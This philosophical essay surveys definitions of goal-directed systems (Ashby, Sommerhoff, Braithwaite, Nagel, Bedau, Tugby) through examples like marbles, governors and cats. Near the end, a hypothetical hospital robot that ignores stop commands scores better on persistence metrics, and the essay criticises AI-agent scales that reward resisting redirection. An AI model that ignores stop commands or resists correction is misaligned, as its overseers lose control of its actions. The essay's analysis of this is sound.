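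1. An observer can learn the disturbance and the response in either order, and the total uncertainty is the same, so H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D).
2. By the assumption, the right-hand side is no greater than H(R) + H_R(E), which is the joint uncertainty about response and outcome.
3. That joint uncertainty is never greater than H(R) + H(E), so H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

The term H_D(R) is zero when the disturbance completely determines the response. Any randomness in the response raises it and so cancels out some of the benefit of having many responses. The regulator therefore has to vary its behavior in step with the disturbances, which requires information about them. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. (He and Roger Conant later argued for a stronger claim, that a good regulator must be a model of what it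 regulates.)

Another of Ashby's problems applies this to human opponents. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its maneuvers by a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His intelligence comes from ten signalers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of what the general would need to counter every possible maneuver. Better intelligence would not be enough, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day.

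The general could still win, because these figures apply only if each maneuver calls for a different order. In practice, one order may deal with thousands of maneuvers. The law is certain because it is about how letters can fit into a table, and Ashby rightly said that no new device or discovery could overturn it. Experiments can only show which table describes a real situation.

Ashby was less careful when he applied the law to politics. He claimed that it limited Hitler's control of Germany to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly called that control total. He added that the future would have to test this. But anyone could test whether the country fits the table. A dictator who cares only that people obey, and not how they spend the rest of the day, has a very large k and can control a great deal with a few orders.

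### How the two schemes fit together

Ashby noticed that his diagram of regulation closely resembled Sommerhoff's diagram of directive correlation. He matched the terms as follows, with the caution that he might be misinterpreting Sommerhoff:

| Sommerhoff | Ashby | Anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|
| Coenetic variable | Disturbance (D) | The plane's speed as the radar measures it |
| Response | Response (R) | The gun's aim |
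| Environmental circumstance | Table (T) | The plane's motion when the gun fires |
| Subsequent occurrence, or focal condition | Outcome (E) | The hit |

The plane's speed is a disturbance, but it is also information needed to aim the gun. Ashby explained that a disturbance reaches the outcome by two paths. One runs through the surroundings and threatens the outcome, as when a faster plane flies clear of the shell. The other runs through the regulator, which can use the information to block the threat. He used this to explain why higher animals have sensitive skins and often look for new experiences instead of shutting the world out for safety. An animal that took in less information would have fewer ways to match its responses to the dangers it meets.

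The third row is a poor match. Sommerhoff's circumstance, here the plane's motion, differs from one occasion to the next, whereas Ashby's table is a fixed list of the outcome each response produces against each disturbance. For the gun, the table would show that an aim of 2,400 meters hits a plane flying at 120 meters per second and misses one flying at 100. The plane's motion is therefore one of the table's inputs, along with the aim. The comparison still holds because both schemes require the response to vary with the disturbance so that the outcome stays the same.

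A system can stay "the same" while it moves. Ashby's example was a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The searchlight swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, but its angle relative to the aircraft stays at zero. A chase therefore counts as regulation in the same sense as a steady body temperature, provided the observer picks the right quantity to measure. The gun holds the distance between shell and plane at zero, and the salmon reduces its distance from the spawning ground.

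Ashby worked on Sommerhoff's idea for years, and the index to his private journal lists entries from 1958 to 1963 under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*. In them he rewrote the idea in set theory and algebra and tried to derive it from simple equilibrium. One entry from 1961 discusses the idea's need for a goal, which neither scheme supplies. Ashby's first table has three outcomes, R could hold any of them equally well, and nothing in the table marks *a* as the goal. An observer who did not know the rules of the game would have to find the goal by watching which letter kept coming up as D made different moves.

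## How did Braithwaite and Nagel define a goal-directed system?

The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite based his definition on this kind of observation. He presented it in his 1946–47 address to the Aristotelian Society and stated it formally in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He began with a causal chain, a series of events in a system where earlier events cause later ones. The chain's course depends on the system's initial state and on the *field conditions*, which are all the features of the surroundings that affect the chain while it runs.

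### Counting the conditions for success

*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) bases its definition on Braithwaite's and gives the example of a rat in a maze with food at the center. If the maze has four entrances and three doors around the food, and an experimenter can open or close each door, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible arrangements. A hungry rat that finds the food whenever at least one door is open fails only in the four arrangements with every door closed and succeeds in the other 28. Braithwaite called the set of field conditions under which the chain ends in the goal its *variancy*. Behavior is plastic if this set has more than one member.

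Another rat might know only a fixed series of turns from the north entrance through the first door. When it starts there and that door is open, it may run exactly as the previous rat does. But its set has only four members, because it succeeds only from that entrance with that door open, while the other two doors can each be open or closed.

The claim that a rat will succeed in all 28 arrangements is stronger because failure in any of them would refute it, while the claim about the other rat could be refuted in only four. Braithwaite was interested in the variety of circumstances, not the variety of methods. In a suitable maze, a rat that kept to the left-hand wall might do as well as one that explored, and its behavior would be just as plastic.

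Kodaj discusses the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's objection that a fine enough description can make any behavior look plastic. A rat that finds the food from one starting state will also find it from a state that differs by a single molecule, so the observer can count two states. Kodaj answers that the observer should describe the beginning and the end in equal detail. This prevents the double counting, but the observer must still choose how much detail to use, so the size of the set of starting states depends partly on that choice.

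### Prediction without a future cause

Suppose someone rearranges the doors overnight and tells the observer only that at least one is open. The observer does not know which doors are open or where the rat will start. But every arrangement that might be in place belongs to the set of 28, so he can predict that the rat will reach the food, even though he does not know which route it will take.

An observer predicts what the rat will do from its past behavior and what he knows about the doors now. Braithwaite could therefore keep explanations that refer to a goal without treating the goal as a cause.

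He thought such explanations were most useful when people know the set from experience rather than from causal laws. Someone who knew enough about the rat's nervous system could calculate each run without the statement about its goal, but most people who deal with rats don't know that much. However, experience covers only the arrangements someone has tried. If the experimenter puts in a glass wall, the observer has to guess whether the new arrangement belongs to the set.

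### Nagel's system and its variables

Tugby's *Teleology* sets out the definition that the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). The system has a goal state, G, and several parts whose condition affects whether it is in G. A *state variable* describes the condition of each part. Suppose the system is in G, and one variable changes so much that the system would leave G if the other variables stayed the same. Nagel called this a *primary variation*. The system is *directively organized* toward G if, for primary variations within some range, the other variables change in a way that keeps it in G or returns it to G.

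Nagel's standard example is the water content of the blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. (This figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood, but whole blood is nearer 80 percent water.) In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau writes that the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and that both rates change when the water content moves away from 90 percent.

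An example with invented figures shows how the scheme works. The plasma weighs 3,000 grams, made up of 2,700 grams of water and 300 grams of other substances, and G is any water content between 89.5 and 90.5 percent. The three variables, all in grams of water per hour, are the intake from drinking and eating minus the loss from sweating, the amount the kidneys remove, and the amount the muscles release.

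| Situation | Intake minus sweat | Kidneys remove | Muscles release | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | +60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Drinking, nothing else changes | +360 | 100 | 40 | +300 |
| Drinking, with compensation | +360 | 380 | 20 | 0 |
| Sweating, nothing else changes | −140 | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| Sweating, with compensation | −140 | 20 | 160 | 0 |

If the person drinks and nothing else changes, an hour later 3,000 of the plasma's 3,300 grams are water, or 90.9 percent. If he sweats and nothing else changes, 2,500 of its 2,800 grams are water, or 89.3 percent. Both figures are outside G, so both changes are primary variations. With compensation, the water content stays at 90 percent.

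The disturbance can also begin inside the system. If a drug makes the kidneys of a resting person remove 180 grams an hour, the muscles can make up for it by releasing 120.

The range follows from the organs' limits. Suppose the kidneys can remove between 20 and 800 grams of water an hour and the muscles can release up to 200. The water level stays constant when the intake equals what the kidneys remove minus what the muscles release, so the system can keep the level constant for any steady intake from 20 − 200 = −180 to 800 − 0 = 800 grams an hour. A man who loses 500 grams an hour in a desert is outside this range. Even with his kidneys at their minimum and his muscles at their maximum, his blood loses 320 grams an hour and leaves G in less than half an hour.

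Nagel used this range to define degrees of directive organization. A person whose kidneys could remove only 400 grams an hour would have a range of −180 to 400, which lies within the first range, so his system is less directively organized. Like Sommerhoff's measure, Nagel's gives no ranking when neither range contains the other.

For the system that regulates the blood's water content, sweating is a disturbance because it removes water from the blood. For the system that keeps the body near 37°C, sweating on a hot day is a compensation. The same body contains both systems because, in Nagel's scheme, the goal state helps define the system. An observer therefore has to choose a goal before listing the disturbances.

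### The independence condition and the Watt governor

A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and a pendulum comes to rest where it started. Nagel did not want to call them goal-directed. According to Okasha, he followed Sommerhoff and excluded them by adding a requirement he called orthogonality. The variables must be independent, meaning that within certain limits any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the others.

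The marble fails because its position on the side of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary independently. By contrast, no law of nature prevents a person from drinking 360 grams in an hour while his kidneys remove nothing, and this can happen in kidney failure.

In a healthy body, however, the kidneys do respond to drinking. If the variables had to be independent while the system was working, the condition would exclude the systems Nagel wanted to include. After Woodfield criticized his earlier position, Nagel clarified in his 1977 Dewey Lectures at Columbia that the variables have to be independent apart from the connection the system itself creates.

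He illustrated this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

If a mechanic disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, because no known law of nature connects the two. They are connected only because someone has joined the parts. Nagel therefore called the assembled machine goal-directed with respect to a certain speed. He would no longer call it goal-directed if the relation between the arms and the speed were itself a law of nature.

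Nagel's definition was supposed to rest on behavior, yet two engines could respond to every load in the same way and only one would have a goal, because they differ in why their parts move together. Whether a system meets his condition also depends on which laws people know. Suppes (2012) notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel accepted this. In 1961 Nagel had already pointed out that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were seeking their natural places. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis or sometimes depends on the observer's perspective. Critics later described more complicated pendulums that meet his condition, so it may include systems he wanted to exclude.

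### What has the goal, and does the mechanism matter?

Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff all ask what would happen under other conditions, but they attach the goal to different things.

| | What is directed | What makes it directed | What matters about the inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | A chain of events | It would end in the goal under many field conditions | Nothing beyond its effect on the outcome |
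| Sommerhoff | A correlation between response and circumstance | Matching pairs produce the outcome and mismatched pairs do not | The response must depend on the coenetic variable |
| Nagel | A system | Some variables make up for changes in others | The variables must be independent, but any mechanism will do |

The gun whose shell destroys everything in the sky has highly plastic behavior on Braithwaite's definition, because the chain ends with the plane's destruction whatever the plane's speed. Sommerhoff's definition excludes this case. So does Nagel's, because a change in the plane's speed does not threaten the outcome, so there is nothing to make up for. Sommerhoff and Nagel seem right here. Braithwaite's set includes both circumstances that a system overcomes and circumstances that make no difference to it, such as the two doors that the second rat never uses.

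Nagel's scheme requires parts that compensate but does not specify how, so a thermostat, a kidney and a falcon can all satisfy it. Suppes reports that Nagel used the knee jerk as a counterexample to the view that a built-in program is enough to make a system goal-directed. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but the reflex has no persistence. If someone holds the leg still, the body does not raise the foot another way.

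In his review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited* (1980), Suppes explains that Nagel's definition uses no specifically biological terms, which let him argue that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have the same structure as explanations in physics.

### Why the designer's intention does not fix the goal

None of the three definitions mentions who built a system or why. As Tugby explains, these writers wanted to define goals in terms that do not already involve goals. A designer's intention is itself directed at a goal, so using it to define a machine's goal would explain one goal by another. On their view, a machine that came together by accident could have a goal, as long as it compensated in the right way. A designer's intention is also not enough to give a machine the intended goal, as in the case of the radar-controlled gun that destroyed its own commander's car.

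Suppose an engineer wants a steam engine to run at 100 revolutions per minute but fits the governor with the wrong weights, so it holds the engine close to 120. When the load increases, the engine begins to slow, the valve opens and the speed returns to about 120. The engine never settles at 100. Under all three definitions the goal is 120, because the engine settles at that speed under many loads, the valve compensates for changes in load, and each load gets the amount of steam that produces that speed.

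The engineer would call this governor faulty. Bedau considers such cases a problem for anyone who counts every system of this kind as goal-directed, since a defective system would then be directed to the wrong goal. For machines, that conclusion seems right to me.

When a heavy load brings the engine's speed down to 110, the governor speeds the engine up. If the governor were aiming at 100, we would expect it to slow the engine from 120.

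*A Matter of Time* (2026) defends the contrary view that an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas a living thing generates its own most basic goal, which is to go on existing. Machines and living things may differ in where their goals come from. But the engineer specified 100 and built a machine that holds 120, so a machine's goal can differ from the one specified for it.

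Wiener later warned about this gap. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes him writing in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to step in. The engineer has more time, but he still has to step in at the right place. If he brakes the flywheel, the governor lets in more steam, so to get 100 revolutions per minute he has to stop the engine and change the governor's weights.

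## What does the definition get wrong?

A marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. Yet hardly anyone thinks a marble has a goal. Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*, because almost anything that tends toward a steady state passes both tests, whether or not it has a goal.

The definition also leaves out some systems that have goals. A cat waiting all night beside an empty mousehole plainly has a goal, but it never reaches the outcome by which an observer would identify that goal.

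### Pendulums that pass the tests

Nagel tried to exclude marbles and pendulums by requiring independent variables, but he did not make clear which variables he meant. For each possible reading, Bedau either described a pendulum that met the requirement or found that the requirement excluded systems Nagel wanted to keep.

Requiring at least two independent variables to affect the system would still admit systems without goals. It would exclude an ideal pendulum, which swings under gravity alone, but not a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the air temperature, which is independent of gravity. A pendulum hanging from a balloon would also qualify, because gravity pulls on it slightly less as the balloon rises, and the balloon's height depends on the air pressure. Neither pendulum has a goal. Most real pendulums meet the requirement too, because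 things like air resistance affect them.

However, only gravity brings the bob back. Temperature and air pressure don't help, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the blood's water content. Nagel could therefore require two independent restoring forces. Bedau answers with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. When someone pushes the bob aside, gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the same point, but the bob still has no goal.

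Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude gravity and the magnet, which do not work together, but it would also exclude Nagel's standard example. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood but not to each other, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

Another reading of the definition requires the disturbance to be independent of the response. This excludes every pendulum, but also healthy kidneys. Nagel therefore required only that the parts be independent once disconnected, as the Watt governor and its engine are.

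Bedau points out that a bowl passes the same test if someone shatters it. In a whole bowl, the marble's position determines the slope beneath it, and the slope determines how strongly the marble rolls back. On a heap of broken pieces, the slope at any position could be anything. So the connection in the bowl depends on the arrangement of its parts as well as on the laws of nature, and the same is true of the governor. This seems to refute Nagel's final version.

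The last proposal is that the link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies with a deliberately absurd machine. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band above an electromagnet, and this pendulum hangs from the bob of another inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the chamber's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These links are very indirect, but the machine is still only a complicated pendulum.

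These examples show that complexity is not enough, but they leave open whether another condition would work. A thermostat uses a small signal to control a separate supply of energy, while a marble rolls back using only the energy that the push gave it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have excluded the marble as passive. But a star would pass their energy test. If fusion in a star's core speeds up, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the fusion, yet nobody thinks the star is trying to keep its temperature steady.

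Tugby describes a stricter condition that requires negative feedback with something like a sensor. This excludes marbles and pendulums, and probably stars. But if a system has to receive signals from its target, it cannot have a goal when the target doesn't exist. Taylor raised this objection with the example of someone searching for the fountain of youth.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

Even when the target exists, a system may never reach it. A homing missile that follows a decoy never hits its target, but it is surely aiming at something. Lowell Nissen, a philosopher who wrote about purpose in biology, called definitions like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because an observer identifies the goal by watching the system reach it under various conditions.

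Scheffler considered dropping the requirement that the behavior reach its goal, but saw that the same behavior could then fit several goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, it could be waiting for a mouse or hoping for a bird. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who may sometimes have cried at night while his parents were asleep. He could have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened next settles which. If a goal is just a pattern of behavior, and the behavior fits several goals equally well, then there is no fact about which goal the cat or the baby had.

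The obvious repair is to say that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it, changing its movements as necessary. Philosophers call such a claim about what would happen a *counterfactual*. Sommerhoff's directive correlation already depended on counterfactuals, and Tugby thinks they offer the best chance of defining goals without mentioning goals or intentions. But philosophers had tried to define dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, in the same way, and Tugby shows that the problems they met also arise for goals.

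Suppose the cat's owner is standing nearby and would distract the cat with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The counterfactual is then false, although the cat is waiting for a mouse. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described an electrical equivalent, a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow, but the wire is live until it is touched. Nissen had already given similar human examples in 1981, including someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

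The philosopher David Lewis tried to solve this problem for dispositions by assuming that the object keeps the internal features responsible for the disposition. The counterfactual would then be about a cat that keeps its appetite for mice for the next few minutes, so the salmon case would no longer be a counterexample. But if a sheet of glass covered the hole and the mouse appeared behind it, the cat would still want the mouse but would not catch it. Similarly, boron rods in a pile of uranium absorb radiation and prevent a chain reaction without changing the uranium's disposition to have one.

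Scheffler noticed an error in the opposite direction. The cat crouching at a mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down, so the definition implies that its crouching is directed at getting cream. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if someone struck it, because the noise would annoy a man nearby enough to make him tear it apart.

Woodfield suggested that Braithwaite could deal with interference by adding the condition that no obstacles are present. But "obstacle" is hard to define. Nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is instead anything that would prevent the catch, the statement means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. The same could be said of a marble jumping out of its bowl, so the statement doesn't distinguish the cat from the marble.

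The difficulty of telling whether the cat is after a mouse or cream is less serious than some of the others, because an observer can look at what keeps the cat crouching there. The cat would stay if someone removed all the cream from the house, but it would probably leave if someone filled the hole with plaster and cleaned away the smell of mice.

An observer can also list the conditions in advance, such as a hungry cat, an uncovered hole and no better food within reach. This is not circular, because the list can be written in terms of glass and salmon without referring to goals. But the answer then depends on the list, and nothing in the cat's behavior determines which list to use.

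The comparison with dispositions is also partly reassuring, since chemists call salt soluble even though philosophers have not agreed on a definition of solubility. Tugby does not claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition of goals is impossible. His argument gives us reason to ask what makes the counterfactuals true, but no reason to abandon the idea of a goal.

### Value and history

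Bedau thinks the behavior of marbles and pendulums lacks value. Their return to equilibrium need not be good for anyone or anything, whereas finding grubs is good for a woodpecker and a steady engine is good for the people who use it.

To support this, Bedau imagines two cases. In one, a creature's organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In the other, people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves exactly as before in both cases, but now its movements serve a purpose. He argues that value makes the difference. Adding the marble to a larger system would not be enough, because a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

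This evidence is weaker than it looks. Tugby points out that a coat peg has a function, because it contributes to somebody's goals, but has no goal of its own. The marble in Bedau's examples could likewise have a function but no goal, because it helps the creature achieve its goal of keeping its balance.

Bedau's view also requires a theory of value, as he admits, to explain why water is good for a plant but not, he thinks, for the whirlpool in a draining bath, which also needs water to continue. He says that value is necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and that this requirement may be met if someone only believed or intended the behavior to be valuable.

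The radar-controlled gun that destroyed its own commander's car is a difficult case for him. Nobody intended the pursuit or benefited from it, but the gun followed the car just as it would have followed an enemy plane. Value may contribute something to the meaning of "goal", but it made no difference to how the gun responded to the car's turns.

The philosopher Larry Wright looked to the history that explains the behavior. As Koons (1998) states the idea, one thing occurs for the sake of another if it tends to bring the other about and occurs *because* it tends to do so. Wright called this pattern a "consequence-etiology" (Garson, *Function and Teleology*), meaning that a consequence of the thing helps explain it. Natural selection is the clearest source of such patterns. If cats wait at mouseholes because waiting there fed earlier cats, then a cat at a mousehole is waiting for a mouse even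 if the hole is empty. By contrast, the fact that earlier rolls ended at the bottom does not explain why a marble rolls downhill.

This handles the cat better than the counterfactual does, but it has problems too. *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (2022) objects that the analysis does not remove the threat of backward causation for nonhuman behavior and cannot account for some behavior aimed at impossible goals. For example, searching for the fountain of youth does not tend to produce the fountain. And if "because" refers to selection or design, a thermostat that formed by accident has no goal, even though it would heat a cold room as reliably as a factory-made one.

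Wright's own example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day, shows another difficulty. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters could check with artificial lights, while the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha corrects the biology, saying the movement probably evolved because it helps plankton avoid something like predators. If so, plankton move this way because it tends to keep them away from predators, and Wright's formula makes avoiding predators a goal as well. Experimenters can use lights to find out what the plankton respond to, but the reason they respond to it lies in their evolutionary history.

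### Representation and power

Woodfield thought that having a goal primarily means wanting something, and that people extend the idea to systems with an inner state sufficiently like wanting. This explains why the cat is after a mouse if it has a mouse in mind, regardless of what comes out of the hole or how it would respond to cream. It also explains how someone can look for a thing that does not exist.

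The drawback is that many of the standard examples, such as Nagel's tadpole, do not seem to represent anything. The philosopher F. R. Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. Tugby replies that people can read the dial that way, but the thermostat has nothing like a mind in which to represent a temperature to itself.

Garson describes a deeper difficulty with explaining goals by representations. Philosophers often say that a representation is wrong when it fails to perform its function, but Nagel and Tugby explain functions as contributions to a system's goals. Accepting all three explanations would therefore be circular.

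Okasha still considers inner representation the best prospect for anyone who thinks goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world. A system could have an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents its goal, compare this with its actual state and change the actual state to match. Okasha says some animals work this way, but he is unsure whether the account covers processes such as the growth of an embryo.

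It is also hard to tell from behavior what an animal represents. *Portia* spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to study the ground before they set off. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see, even though its behavior looks like planning.

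Tugby proposes that goal-directed systems have real powers, which cannot be reduced to facts about how the systems behave. A cube of salt is soluble even if it stays dry forever, because its solubility is directed at dissolving. Similarly, the cat has a power directed at catching mice even if no mouse ever comes, and the glass only prevents the cat from exercising it. On this view, the power makes the counterfactuals true, and persistent behavior is evidence of a goal but does not constitute it.

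This solution allows for failure, but it has to explain how a state of the cat can be directed at an event that never happens. Tugby answers that the state is directed at a *type* of event, and that types exist even if no event of that type ever occurs. This is a version of Platonism, and many philosophers would hesitate to accept it just to explain a cat's behavior.

The powers also resemble the faculty of memory that James criticized. A power to catch mice does not explain why the cat waits at this hole or how it knows when to pounce. Tugby could fairly reply that he wants to explain what makes certain statements about the cat true, and that it is up to biologists to explain how cats hunt.

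However, his proposal does not solve the equilibrium problem. On the theory he uses, every power is directed at something, even an electron's. He suggests that the goal-directed powers are the plastic and persistent ones, which raises the question of the marble again.

### Goals and mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, start from the fact that goal-directed activities can go wrong. They describe persistence and plasticity as the behaviorist way to characterize goals, but argue that these activities share a standard of correctness. For example, a blood clot should form only when there is an injury, in the right place, at the right time and at the right size. A marble that flies over the rim of its bowl has not made a mistake, so this approach does not seem to count it as goal-directed.

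Hill and colleagues give a useful explanation of how mistakes happen. Platelets, the cell fragments in blood that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short repeating sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. In Hill and colleagues' terms, this sequence is a *marker* for the injury. If a fatty deposit in an artery presents the same sequence, a clot can form where there is no injury and block the artery. Animals also use markers to stop eating. Food takes hours to nourish the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. A full stomach is one of the markers that end the meal much sooner.

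In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected that Nagel would have to call destroying the body the goal of this behavior. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy an infection, but the immune system cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those on an infectious agent.

The same reasoning changes the conclusion about the torpedo that hits a noisy buoy instead of a silent ship. If noise is only a marker for ships, the torpedo was seeking a ship and hit the buoy by mistake. It would behave the same way if it were seeking the source of the noise, so identifying its goal requires something other than its behavior, such as what the navy wanted. For organisms, Hill and colleagues rely mainly on what an animal needs to survive.

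Observers have to know what counts as success before they can call anything a mistake, and people may disagree about that, especially for machines. For example, to predict what a torpedo that steers toward noise will hit, an observer should treat noise as its goal, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know that it was supposed to hit ships.

### How much of the definition survives

Perhaps the marble does have a goal, in a very weak sense. Tugby is open to this, since Braithwaite and Nagel thought that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. The marble returns after a narrow range of pushes inside its bowl but not once it is out, while a homing missile can correct for much more. Tugby cites earlier work by the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock in support. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) warn that people like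 to divide things into two classes even when they gain little by it.

Nagel resisted this option because he thought the term would be superfluous if nearly every process were goal-directed. But a term that applies to nearly everything can still be useful if it applies in different degrees. Nearly every object has a temperature, for example, and the word is useful because some objects are hotter than others. The drawback of this option is that the definitions of Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel do not always provide a way to rank two systems by how goal-directed they are, whereas physicists can measure temperature.

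Okasha raises the more skeptical possibility that a tadpole's development, a firefly's mating display and the production of immune cells have nothing in common except that they strike people as purposive. Psychologists have found that from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. Bedau rejects a related idea, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Undiscovered animals have goals that nobody has thought about, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal. Okasha may be right that his examples form no natural group, but anyone can check whether a particular system returns to a particular state after a particular disturbance.

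Persistence fails as a complete definition. Okasha concludes that no version of it can at once exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches, and the attempts to repair it support his conclusion. But the test is still useful under all the rival theories, because even a biologist who thinks that goals are representations or powers has to watch what an animal does when something gets in its way.

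How much we can learn about an animal's goal from its persistence depends on the disturbance. If a cat walks around a chair on its way to the kitchen, it may be after a mouse, some cream or a warm place to sleep. If it ignores a bowl of cream to keep watching a mouse hole, it is less likely to be after cream. If it caught mice at one open hole after another, that would be strong evidence that it was after mice, though a night spent at an empty hole would be only weak evidence against this.

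The marble example matters less to someone who gets in a system's way than to a philosopher. A strong spring closes a door on a visitor's foot whether or not the spring has a goal. Before putting his foot there, the visitor needs to know how hard the spring pushes and whether anything will stop it.

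## Over which disturbances must the goal be kept?

Every definition of a goal-directed system allows for limits on the disturbances the system can overcome. A spring that can close a door against someone's foot, for example, cannot close it against a steel wedge. Nagel required compensation only for changes within some range. Sommerhoff specified a set of values for the coenetic variable, Braithwaite specified a set of field conditions, and Ashby listed the disturbances as the rows of a table.

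The definitions do not work without these clauses. If a system had to reach its outcome under every possible disturbance, nothing would be goal-directed, because a large enough explosion stops anything. Almost everything would be goal-directed, including the marble, if overcoming one disturbance were enough. So "goal-directed" is short for "directed toward this outcome over these disturbances", much as a waterproof watch is waterproof down to some depth. One number is enough to specify the watch's limit, but disturbances differ in kind as well as in size, so someone has to list them.

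### One robot, several verdicts

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, and its engineers count a run as a success if the medicine arrives within half an hour. They make 100 runs with each of four disturbances and get these results, which are invented:

| Disturbance | What the robot does | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked corridor | Takes another route | 96 |
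| Low battery | Recharges, then continues | 90 |
| Person in its path | Waits for the person to move | 70 |
| Stop command | Stops until someone restarts it | 0 |

Suppose the robot counts as goal-directed if it succeeds in at least 90 of 100 runs under every disturbance in the class. It passes if the class contains only blocked corridors and low batteries. The same robot fails if the engineers add people in its path, and fails completely if they add stop commands.

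The engineers could use an average instead. The plain average of the four results is 64 percent. But if a typical 1,000 disturbances consist of 600 blocked corridors, 290 low batteries, 100 people and 10 stop commands, the robot makes 907 deliveries and passes. Suppose a second robot behaves identically, except that it ignores the stop command in 95 runs out of 100. Its weighted average is about 92 percent, compared with 91 for the first. A nurse would care a great deal about this difference in behavior, but it barely changes the average.

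Testing the robot only under the conditions its designers built it for does not solve the problem, because those conditions include people pressing the stop button. When the robot stops, the designers consider it to be working properly, even though the medicine does not arrive.

Some scales for AI systems give their highest marks for withstanding opposition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects criteria for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The top level on its persistence scale is "Robust to adversarial or high-noise perturbations", and the paper also describes a test of purpose that counts resistance to adversarial redirection toward the stability of a goal. Rewarding resistance makes sense if a thief is trying to redirect the medicine. But a nurse might give the robot the same order, and a tester who did not distinguish the nurse from the thief would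 give the second robot the better mark.

The verdict also depends on how specifically the observer describes the goal. If the goal is to deliver the medicine *unless someone says stop*, the first robot succeeds in all 100 runs with a stop command. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this problem with a mouse in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that the mouse has no single score independent of how its goal is described. But once someone has fixed the goal and the disturbances, how often the robot arrives is a fact that people can measure, just as they can measure speed once they have chosen a reference frame.

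### Putting a number on persistence

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition and proposed formulas for the two properties. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a thing makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. P is 1 if every move is in the right direction and 0 if the thing wanders at random.

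They applied this to *E. coli* bacteria swimming along a channel toward a chemical that attracts them. By chance, half of the moves would go toward the chemical, so R is 0.5. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means only about 52 moves in 100 went toward it.

Lee and McShea measure plasticity as 1/S, where S is how much farther an object travels, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance. An object that always heads straight for its goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 with the finish line at one place in the channel and 0.50 with it at another. Both scores include only bacteria that reached the line.

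Lee and McShea also had a person search by touch, 40 times, for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. At moderate distances from the source, his persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 and his plasticity was 0.18. He was more persistent and less plastic than the bacteria, which suggests that the two properties are partly independent. Lee and McShea sensibly do not rank the two species, because the tasks had so little in common.

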